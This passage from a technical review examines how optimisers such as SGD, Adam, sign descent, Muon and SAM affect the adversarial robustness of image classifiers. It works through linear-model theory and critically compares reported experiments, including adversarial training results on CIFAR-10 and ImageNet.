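2. After about 110 steps, the error on the first wave has shrunk enough for the third pixel's derivative to become positive. The step changes to $0.01 \times (1, 1, -1)$, which corrects the first two waves but also lowers the weight on the third wave by about 0.008.
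3. After about 530 more steps, the error on the first wave reaches zero. The middle pixel's derivative now alternates in sign, and so do the changes to the third wave's weight, which therefore cancel.

The weight on the third wave ends near $-4.3$, and nothing in the training data can correct it. A smaller step size wouldn't help, because sign descent would take proportionally more steps.

If the optimiser took the sign in wave coordinates instead, the third entry of the gradient would always be zero and the third weight would stay at 0.02. The effect is another case where sign descent depends on the choice of axes. However, sign descent is much faster here, fitting both useful weights in about 820 steps, while gradient descent with the same $\eta$ needs about 280,000 to bring the second within 0.01 of its target.

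For a model that fits the data exactly, the expected loss under the worst Euclidean perturbation of length $\epsilon$ is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \, \|w\|_2^2.$$

Ma and colleagues call this the adversarial risk. They predicted that sign descent's risk would be 1.04 to 1.15 times that of gradient descent, and measured a ratio of 1.146.

A ratio of 1.146 is a small effect, since it means the weight vector is only 7% longer. The analysis also covers only Euclidean attacks, but the effect of attacks in other norms can be computed from the same weights. The next table shows the largest change in the output per unit of budget, which is the dual norm of the pixel weights.

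| Attack | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| $\ell_2$ | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 17.0 | 20.5 |

Sign descent's disadvantage grows to 21% under max-norm attacks, but it has the advantage under $\ell_1$ attacks, as in Khoury's problem. The paper didn't test its networks against $\ell_1$ attacks. Doing so would be a good way to check whether the linear theory describes them.

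The result also depends on small initial weights, because gradient descent keeps whatever weight the empty wave starts with. If that weight started at 4.3, sign descent would bring it close to zero and end with the more robust solution, contrary to Ma and colleagues' conclusion that gradient descent's solution is always the more robust one in this setting. In a problem with many empty frequencies, the initial weights alone can make gradient descent's solution fragile, unless they start at zero.

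### From three weights to a network

Any uneven scaling of the pixels' gradients, such as Adam's, can introduce a wave that the gradient lacks, so the mechanism doesn't require exact signs. In the three-pixel experiment, Adam's errors on the two useful waves closely followed those of sign descent, and Adam and RMSprop both ended with a higher adversarial risk than gradient descent.

Part of the argument also applies to networks, because the gradient for a neuron in a fully connected first layer is a weighted sum of inputs and can't contain a frequency that no input contains. But real pictures do contain faint high frequencies, and small convolutional filters are applied to patches in which few patterns are completely absent. The two optimisers may therefore differ in speed, with SGD changing the weights on faint patterns slowly and Adam changing them almost as fast as the others. The experiments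 with band-limited noise are compatible with this, but they don't show where in the network the sensitivity arises.

Ma and colleagues connect the linear result to deep networks by replacing the length of the weights with a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input. They compute the constant for each layer and multiply the results to get an upper bound for the whole network. Networks trained with SGD have the lowest bound on all seven data sets.

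This supports the explanation less than it seems to. The product combines the worst cases of every layer as if one perturbation could hit them all at once, so the bound may be far above the true constant. On CIFAR-100, SGD's bound is only 3% below Adam's, yet its robust accuracy is 10 points higher. Between Adam and RMSprop, the one with the lower bound is more robust on five of the seven data sets.

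The bound also does not account for the size of the scores, which affects the distance to the boundary as much as their steepness does. A fairer comparison would divide each bound by a typical gap between the two highest scores.

### Learning rate, weight decay and batch size

Khoury chose learning rates for robustness, while Ma and colleagues chose them for clean accuracy. Under max-norm attacks on MNIST, RMSprop was the most robust optimiser in Khoury's comparison and the least robust in Ma and colleagues'. The networks and training lengths also differed, so the way learning rates were chosen may not fully explain the difference in RMSprop's ranking, but other evidence shows that it can matter.

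In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using SGD throughout and varying its settings. They ran two black-box attacks on the networks, each with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The transfer attack was built on the attacker's own models, and the query attack used up to 500 queries per image.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
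|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |

Raising the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.08 increased accuracy by 7 points under the query attack and by 1 point on clean data. The 7-point gain is larger than the average gap between SGD and Adam on CIFAR-10 in Ma and colleagues' experiments, although the attacks are too different for an exact comparison. Ma and colleagues selected SGD learning rates between 0.05 and 0.3, mostly within the range that did best against the query attack here, so some of SGD's lead may come from its large learning rates.

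Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite trends to smoothness. A larger learning rate tends to lead SGD to a flatter minimum, where the loss also changes more smoothly with the input. A smooth model is harder to attack directly, but the attacker's own models are usually smooth too, so perturbations built on them transfer more easily to a smooth target. If adaptive optimisers produce less smooth networks, those networks could be less robust to direct attacks, the only kind Ma and colleagues tested, and more robust to transfer attacks.

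*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) comes closest to testing optimisers under transfer attacks. It built ensembles from networks trained with nine optimisers, including Adam, RMSprop and Rprop. Mixing optimisers within an ensemble had no distinguishable effect on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ($-0.1$ points), whereas tuning each network's settings independently added about 35 points. This shows that variety in optimisers doesn't help an ensemble, but an ensemble trained entirely with SGD could still differ in robustness from one trained entirely with Adam.

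Weight decay is the most important setting missing from the seven-data-set comparison. It pulls weights towards zero even where the data have no effect on them, so with either SGD or an adaptive optimiser it could remove weight from frequencies that are absent from the data. Zimmer and Karame found that stronger weight decay tended to improve robustness to query-based attacks but reduce robustness to transfer attacks. A new comparison would have to tune weight decay separately for each method, since *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Adam is more sensitive to it than AdamW.

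Batch size also affects whether a comparison is fair. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (2026) finds that SGD tends to perform better with small batches and Adam with large ones, and that the crossover depends on the data and the architecture. The paper measures ordinary performance, but a robustness comparison at a single batch size may likewise favour one optimiser.

### Later evidence, transformers and Muon

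*Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) partly replicates the result for noise. It tested the ten best models from each optimiser's grid search on pictures with randomly flipped pixels. With noise, SGD's average error was lower than Adam's on every task, and the gap widened in almost all cases as the noise increased. Averaging over ten tuned models makes an unlucky learning rate a less likely explanation. Because the flips were random, the test does not measure robustness to attacks.

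There is little evidence for transformers. Ma and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained with Adam and trained only its final classifier on Imagenette with each optimiser. Under attacks with a max-norm budget of 1/255, accuracy was 1.3% with SGD, 0.7% with Adam and 0.8% with RMSprop. Since all three classifiers used the same Adam-trained features and almost completely failed, the test can't show how the optimiser affects the robustness of a whole transformer.

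The available robustness measurements for Muon come from *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which trained its networks on adversarial examples, so they don't settle whether Muon's bias makes a normally trained network more robust. If a layer's gradient matrix has no component at some input frequency, Muon's orthogonalised step has none either, so the empty-frequency mechanism shouldn't affect the first layer. An experiment with band-limited noise could test this.

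### When weak features are useful

The strongest contrary result concerns a different kind of robustness. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on six benchmarks in which an easy but misleading feature, such as a coloured patch, predicts the label for most training examples. Networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with SGD on test examples where the easy feature no longer predicts the label. The SGD networks relied more on that feature, while the Adam networks also learned harder ones.

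The cause is similar to that of Adam's weakness in the other experiments. Sign-like steps give weak features more weight, which helps if those features carry information about the label and hurts if they don't. In Khoury's problem and the three-pixel example, the weak features carry no information needed to classify a new input.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent and sign descent learn different boundaries when they train a two-layer ReLU network on data with two informative features. The negative class forms one cluster on the left, and the positive class forms two on the right, one above the other. Gradient descent learns a straight vertical boundary that uses only the horizontal feature, while sign descent uses both features and learns a boundary that bends around the negative cluster, which gives a lower test error under suitable conditions.

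They don't measure resistance to norm-bounded attacks, but we can calculate it from the distances between the cluster centres and the decision boundary. In one of their illustrations, the cluster centres are at $(-0.375, 0)$ and $(0.225, \pm 0.3)$. In the limit of a very wide network, sign descent's boundary is $3x_1 + |x_2| = 0$. The smallest distance from any centre to the boundary is as follows.

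| Boundary | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $x_1 = 0$ | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Sign descent, $3x_1 + \lvert x_2\rvert = 0$ | 0.308 | 0.244 |

Sign descent's boundary is farther from the data than gradient descent's under both norms, although the linear theory predicts the opposite for the max norm. A linear classifier can't produce the bent boundary, so the margin theorem for linear models doesn't cover this case.

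## The choice of optimiser inside adversarial training

Adversarial training involves two norms, the attack's and the optimiser's. In a linear model, the solution depends on both, and the attack's norm has more influence as the attack budget grows. In deep networks, changing the optimiser can change robust accuracy by several points. Learning rate and weight decay have effects of similar size, which makes most comparisons of optimisers hard to interpret.

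### The smallest weights that withstand the attack

For a linear classifier, the worst max-norm perturbation lowers every score $s_i$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training with the exponential loss minimises

$$L(w) = \sum_i e^{-(s_i - \epsilon\|w\|_1)}.$$

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues analysed steepest descent on this loss, in the limit of very short steps. Write $\|w\|$ for the optimiser's norm, which may be any $\ell_r$ norm. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the largest budget that some linear classifier withstands on every training example, and suppose that $\epsilon$ is smaller. The robust margin

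$$\min_i \frac{s_i - \epsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|}$$

then converges to its largest possible value, $\gamma_\epsilon$. Equivalently, the weights converge in direction to the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i - \epsilon\|w\|_1 \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Training approaches the smallest weights, measured in the optimiser's norm, that classify every perturbed example correctly with a score of at least 1. For attacks bounded in a norm other than the max norm, the dual of that norm replaces $\|w\|_1$.

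The proof for ordinary training extends to adversarial training with one new step. Let $w^\star$ have norm 1 and reach the margin $\gamma_\epsilon$. Moving the weights along $w^\star$ raises $\|w\|_1$ at a rate of at most $\|w^\star\|_1$, so it raises the robust score of every example at a rate of at least $\gamma_\epsilon$. Hence $\|\nabla L\|_* \ge \gamma_\epsilon L$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

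The same solution also minimises a mixture of the two norms. For any weights with every $s_i \ge 1$, the definition of $\gamma_\epsilon$ implies that $1 - \epsilon\|w\|_1 \le \gamma_\epsilon\|w\|$. Rearranged, this is $\gamma_\epsilon\|w\| + \epsilon\|w\|_1 \ge 1$, with equality for the solution that training approaches, scaled so that its smallest score is 1. Training therefore solves

$$\min_w \; \|w\| + \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma_\epsilon} \, \|w\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

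With no attack, only the optimiser's norm remains. As $\epsilon$ grows, $\gamma_\epsilon$ shrinks, and both changes increase the weight on the $\ell_1$ norm, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches $\epsilon^*$. For coordinate descent, the optimiser's norm is also the $\ell_1$ norm, so the budget doesn't affect the solution.

In the four-feature example, $x = (3, 1, 1, 1)$, the robust score for positive weights is the inner product of $w$ with $(3 - \epsilon, 1 - \epsilon, 1 - \epsilon, 1 - \epsilon)$. When $\epsilon$ is below 1, gradient descent's solution points along this vector, while sign descent's stays at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. When $\epsilon$ is above 1, any weight on the three weak features lowers the robust score, so every method puts all its weight on the first feature. The table gives the max-norm distance from $x$ to the boundary.

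| Training budget $\epsilon$ | Sign descent | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Here the optimiser stops mattering at a third of the largest separable budget, $\epsilon^* = 3$. In general, its influence is certain to vanish only as the budget approaches $\epsilon^*$. A classifier that withstands $\epsilon^*$ has some training example at that distance from its boundary, so its smallest robust score is zero. Dividing that score by any norm still gives zero, so all such classifiers tie, whichever norm the optimiser uses. The loss can't reach zero at $\epsilon^*$, so the convergence result applies only below it. This explains why Faghri and colleagues recovered coordinate descent's classifier through adversarial training only when they set the budget to the largest possible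 value.

### Coordinate and gradient descent on synthetic data

All these solutions withstand the training attack on the training data, but they can differ on new data. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues compare upper bounds on the test error under attack for classifiers with a small $\ell_1$ norm and classifiers with a small $\ell_2$ norm. Let $u$ be the weights of the true rule behind the labels, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of training examples. Apart from constants, the attack adds

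$$\frac{\epsilon\|u\|_1}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{to the } \ell_1 \text{ bound and} \quad \frac{\epsilon\sqrt d \, \|u\|_2}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{to the } \ell_2 \text{ bound.}$$

Suppose there are 512 features and the true rule uses four of them, each with weight 1. The numerator is then $4\epsilon$ in the $\ell_1$ bound and about $45\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ bound. If the rule uses all 512 features with weight 1, both numerators are $512\epsilon$. A preference for small $\ell_1$ norm should therefore help most when few features matter. It can hurt when the rule uses every feature but most entries of each input are zero. The $\ell_2$ bound is then lower, even under a max-norm attack, because the part of it that doesn't depend on the attack is much smaller.

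They tested this with 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. They first ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate $\epsilon^*$, then trained with attack budgets below $\epsilon^*$, normally stopping each method at the same training loss. When the rule and the inputs were both dense, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well without an attack. Under adversarial training with few examples, both methods fitted the perturbed training data perfectly, but robust test accuracy was over 20 points lower for gradient descent. The bounds predicted similar results for the two methods on dense data, so they don't explain the size of this effect.

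When the rule used only about four features, coordinate descent did better even without an attack, and the attack widened the gap. With sparse inputs and a dense rule, gradient descent could still do better. The methods' results also became more similar as the budget approached $\epsilon^*$, as the theory predicts. The more robust method was sometimes less accurate on clean inputs. For example, on dense data with a budget of half $\epsilon^*$, coordinate descent was more robust than gradient descent but less accurate on clean inputs.

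Gradient descent gained much the same advantage as coordinate descent when each weight was written as a difference of two squares, $w_i = a_i^2 - b_i^2$. This parametrisation turns a bias towards small Euclidean norm into a bias towards small $\ell_1$ norm, as the products $u_i v_i$ do in ordinary training.

### Opposite rankings in two kinds of network

Coordinate descent is too slow for networks, so Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues used networks to compare gradient descent with sign descent. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no intercepts to tell 2s from 7s on small random subsets of MNIST. Without an attack, the two methods had similar test accuracy. With PGD training at a budget of 0.2, sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 points higher on average over three seeds, although both methods reached 100% on the perturbed training images.

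Gradient descent also showed robust overfitting in this experiment, but sign descent did not. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on the test data late in training while still rising on the training data. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is usually gradual and also occurs with multi-step attacks.

In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the ranking reversed and gradient descent was more robust. The difference between the methods grew as the budget increased and the number of training images fell.

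These results don't fit a simple extension of the linear theory. In a linear model, sign descent favours resistance to $\ell_1$ attacks, so gradient descent should do better under max-norm attacks. The convolutional networks showed that ranking, but they have intercepts, so even the margin theorems for homogeneous networks don't apply to them. The networks with one hidden layer are homogeneous, and they showed the opposite ranking. Evidently, a max-norm bias in the weights doesn't produce the same bias in the input for every architecture. Matching the optimiser's norm to the attack is therefore not a reliable rule for networks.

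The two experiments differed in more than architecture. The small networks used the exponential loss and very small initial weights, and both optimisers had a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. This shared rate doesn't give steps of equal size, because the length of a gradient descent step depends on the size of the gradient. The convolutional networks used cross-entropy and standard initial weights, with a learning rate of 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent, which diverged at the larger rates tried. An experiment that changed only the architecture and tuned both optimisers would show how much of the reversal the architecture causes.

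### Why most adversarial training uses SGD

Most adversarial training uses SGD with momentum. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested this choice on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PGD training and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.51% with SGD and momentum, 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW. Clean accuracy differed much less, at 82.52%, 83.20% and 81.68% respectively. SGD also did better in Khoury's experiments with adversarial training.

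Part of this gap may come from weight decay. Pang and colleagues found that robustness was very sensitive to it. On WRN-34-10, a wide residual network, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. This gain is about as large as the gap between SGD and AdamW.

The same weight decay setting also has very different effects in the two optimisers. Their default was 0.0005, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for AdamW. At each step, AdamW shrinks each weight by the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, which is initially 0.000005%. For SGD the product is a thousand times larger, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies its long-run effect by another ten. If AdamW used the default weight decay, the decay had almost no effect, and a fair comparison would have to tune learning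 rate and weight decay together.

Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, asked whether SGD suits adversarial training. They found that perturbed examples produce larger and noisier weight gradients. As the perturbation budget used in training rose from zero to 10/255, the average gradient length grew from 4.25 to 14.21 and the variance roughly doubled. After a cut in the learning rate, both quantities fell in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training.

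Their remedy, ENGM, limits how much any one example can contribute to the update. If $g_i$ is the weight gradient for example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples, SGD with momentum receives

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \min\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\|g_i\|_2}, \, 1\right) g_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the longest gradient allowed. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Update | AutoAttack | 20-step PGD, best checkpoint | 20-step PGD, end of training |
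|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 46.77% | 50.87% | 44.15% |
| Clipping the batch's average gradient | 47.59% | 51.88% | 46.62% |
| Rescaling every example's gradient to one length | 46.54% | 50.05% | 44.04% |
| ENGM | 49.24% | 53.04% | 52.76% |

(The paper also lists a relative decline of 3.9% for ENGM, but the two accuracies in its row imply 0.5%, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Either way, the decline is much smaller than the 13.2% for SGD.)

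Limiting long gradients helped, but giving all examples gradients of the same length didn't. The size of an example's gradient therefore seems to carry useful information as long as no example dominates the batch. Without an attack, plain SGD was slightly better than ENGM, which supports the view that ENGM corrects a problem specific to adversarial training.

Computing a separate weight gradient for each example makes ENGM take more than eight times as long as SGD. Dabouei and colleagues found a faster approximation that uses the input gradient, whose length is strongly correlated with that of the weight gradient. In logistic regression, both gradients contain the factor $1/(1 + e^s)$, which is large when the model is wrong, and this might explain the correlation. One backward pass gives the input gradients for the whole batch, so the simplest approximation takes only 25% longer than SGD.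 It reached 48.06% accuracy under AutoAttack.

ENGM and Adam both limit the effect of large gradients, but ENGM does it for each example and Adam for each weight. Dabouei and colleagues didn't test Adam, so their results don't show whether this difference explains Adam's weaker performance.

### SGD, AdamW and Muon compared

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (May 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, AdamW and Muon. They trained for 100 passes over the data, using ten steps of Auto-PGD as the attack. The table gives robust accuracy for networks trained and tested on max-norm attacks with a budget of 8/255. Each cell shows accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the end of training.

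| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% / 41.7% | 39.6% / 38.6% | 43.9% / 43.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1% / 37.2% | 42.5% / 41.4% | 46.7% / 43.8% |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.1% / 39.2% | 42.6% / 40.9% | 46.6% / 46.8% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% / 26.2% | 12.1% / 12.9% | 30.4% / 19.9% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% / 25.6% | 12.9% / 6.1% | 31.8% / 23.0% |

At the best checkpoint, Muon led on the two wide residual networks and SGD led on the other three models. Muon beat AdamW on all five. AdamW's very low scores on the two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, reflect failed training rather than a particular weakness to attacks, since its clean accuracy was below 20% on both.

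In a rough test on these networks, the linear theory's prediction for $\ell_1$ attacks did not hold consistently. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW was less robust than SGD to max-norm attacks but more robust to $\ell_1$ attacks (10.1% against 8.1%), consistent with the theory. On the wide networks, however, SGD was clearly more robust to $\ell_1$ attacks, at 8.0% against AdamW's 4.4% on WRN-34-10 and 8.3% against 2.5% on WRN-34-20.

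Yan and colleagues also ran a pilot on ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of max-norm and $\ell_1$ attacks, with one norm picked for each batch. At the best checkpoint, accuracy under max-norm attacks was 22.2% for SGD, 19.0% for Muon and 7.6% for AdamW. Because the test used only 2,000 validation images, the SGD and Muon figures each have a standard error of about 0.9 points. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 8.4% for SGD, 9.3% for Muon and 7.3% for AdamW, so the choice of checkpoint mattered more than the choice between SGD and Muon.

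### Doubts about equal tuning

The strongest reason to doubt Muon's lead is that SGD has done much better elsewhere. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with SGD and reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, using the same budget, batch size and weight decay as the 2026 comparison. That is 8 points above SGD's result in that comparison and more than 5 points above Muon's.

The learning rate is a likely cause. Yan and colleagues give an initial rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, ten times the usual value for SGD. They also report that SGD's robust accuracy fluctuated strongly until about the first cut in the learning rate, as it would if the rate were too high. The same problem may partly explain why Muon started faster than SGD, coming close to its final robustness after 10 to 15 passes on PreActResNet-18.

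It is unclear whether the learning rate of 1.0 also applied to AdamW, because at that rate AdamW could change a weight by about 1 in a single step. For ViT-L, Yan and colleagues lowered AdamW's learning rate to 0.00005 and raised its weight decay to 0.02, but training still failed. On ImageNet, the learning rate started at 1.0 for SGD and 0.0001 for AdamW and Muon. Yan and colleagues report no systematic search for each optimiser, and they say that Muon needs further tuning on ImageNet.

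The rule for choosing checkpoints can also distort comparisons. Checkpoints were selected by accuracy under max-norm attacks, even for networks trained on other attacks. For WRN-34-10 trained on $\ell_1$ attacks, the selected SGD checkpoint came from early in training and had a clean accuracy of only 47.6%. Muon's lead under $\ell_1$ attacks was 20 points at the selected checkpoints and 7 points at the end of training.

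The additional AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10 don't settle the matter, because they equal the main results to two decimal places for all three optimisers. AutoAttack adds three attacks to Auto-PGD and would normally find at least a few more errors, so the matching numbers are weak evidence that an independent test was run.

### SAM and the decline late in training

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, applies the idea of an attack to the weights. Each step first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

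$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L\!\left(w + \rho \, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}\right).$$

SAM temporarily moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss fastest under the Euclidean norm. It therefore tends to find weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly.

Yan and colleagues compared SAM with Muon on two networks. After training on max-norm attacks, Muon had the higher accuracy under those attacks at the best checkpoint, by 46.7% to 46.1% on WRN-34-10 and 30.4% to 28.1% on ViT-B. By the end of training, SAM was ahead on both, by 46.2% to 43.8% and 28.5% to 19.9%. They repeated the comparison with three other training attacks, and SAM had the higher final accuracy under max-norm attacks in seven of the eight combinations of network and training attack.

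SAM needs one extra gradient computation per step. This would nearly double the time for ordinary training, but in adversarial training the ten-step attack already takes most of the time. In one comparison, SAM took only 12% longer than Muon.

SAM and ENGM change the update in different ways, but both greatly reduced the late decline. Muon didn't reliably prevent it. Its worst case was WRN-34-20 trained on mixed attacks, where accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1% while accuracy under max-norm attacks fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%. Validating against attacks in only one norm could miss such a failure. Yan and colleagues recommend stopping training early, based on accuracy under all the attacks that matter.

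### The bound on spectral growth

Yan and colleagues suggest that Muon may help because it limits how fast a weight matrix can grow. With weight decay $\lambda$, Muon's update is

$$W \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda) W - \eta U,$$

where the orthogonalised step $U$ has spectral norm 1. By the triangle inequality, the new spectral norm is at most $(1 - \eta\lambda)\|W\| + \eta$. If $\|W\|$ is at most $1/\lambda$, this expression is too, so a matrix that starts below $1/\lambda$ never exceeds it. Lion has the same limit on the size of each weight, for the same reason.

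In a simple feed-forward network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz bound of the kind Ma and colleagues computed. Muon limits each norm, but the limits are far too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, each limit is 2,000, or about 2,200 after allowing for errors in the orthogonalisation. For CIFAR-10 images and a max-norm budget of 8/255, the guarantee requires the correct label's score to exceed every other score by 2.5 times the product of the layers' limits, which is about 12 million with only two layers. Yan and colleagues accept that the result is not a usable certificate and describe it as a limit on instability during training.

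The measured norms were between about 1 and 55, so the limit never constrained them. The norms also don't explain the differences in robustness, since AdamW had both the smallest spectral norms and the lowest robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18. Each entry of AdamW's steps is also bounded, so weight decay stops its matrices from growing indefinitely too, but the resulting limit on their spectral norm is much looser.

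The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, matched the results better on that network. Its average over the layers stayed near 5 for Muon and was comparable for SGD, but rose to about 50 for AdamW. This suggests that the balance between singular values may matter more than their size, but a comparison of three optimisers on one network can't show that the imbalance causes the lower robustness. Training the network using AdamW with a penalty on the condition number would be a more direct test.
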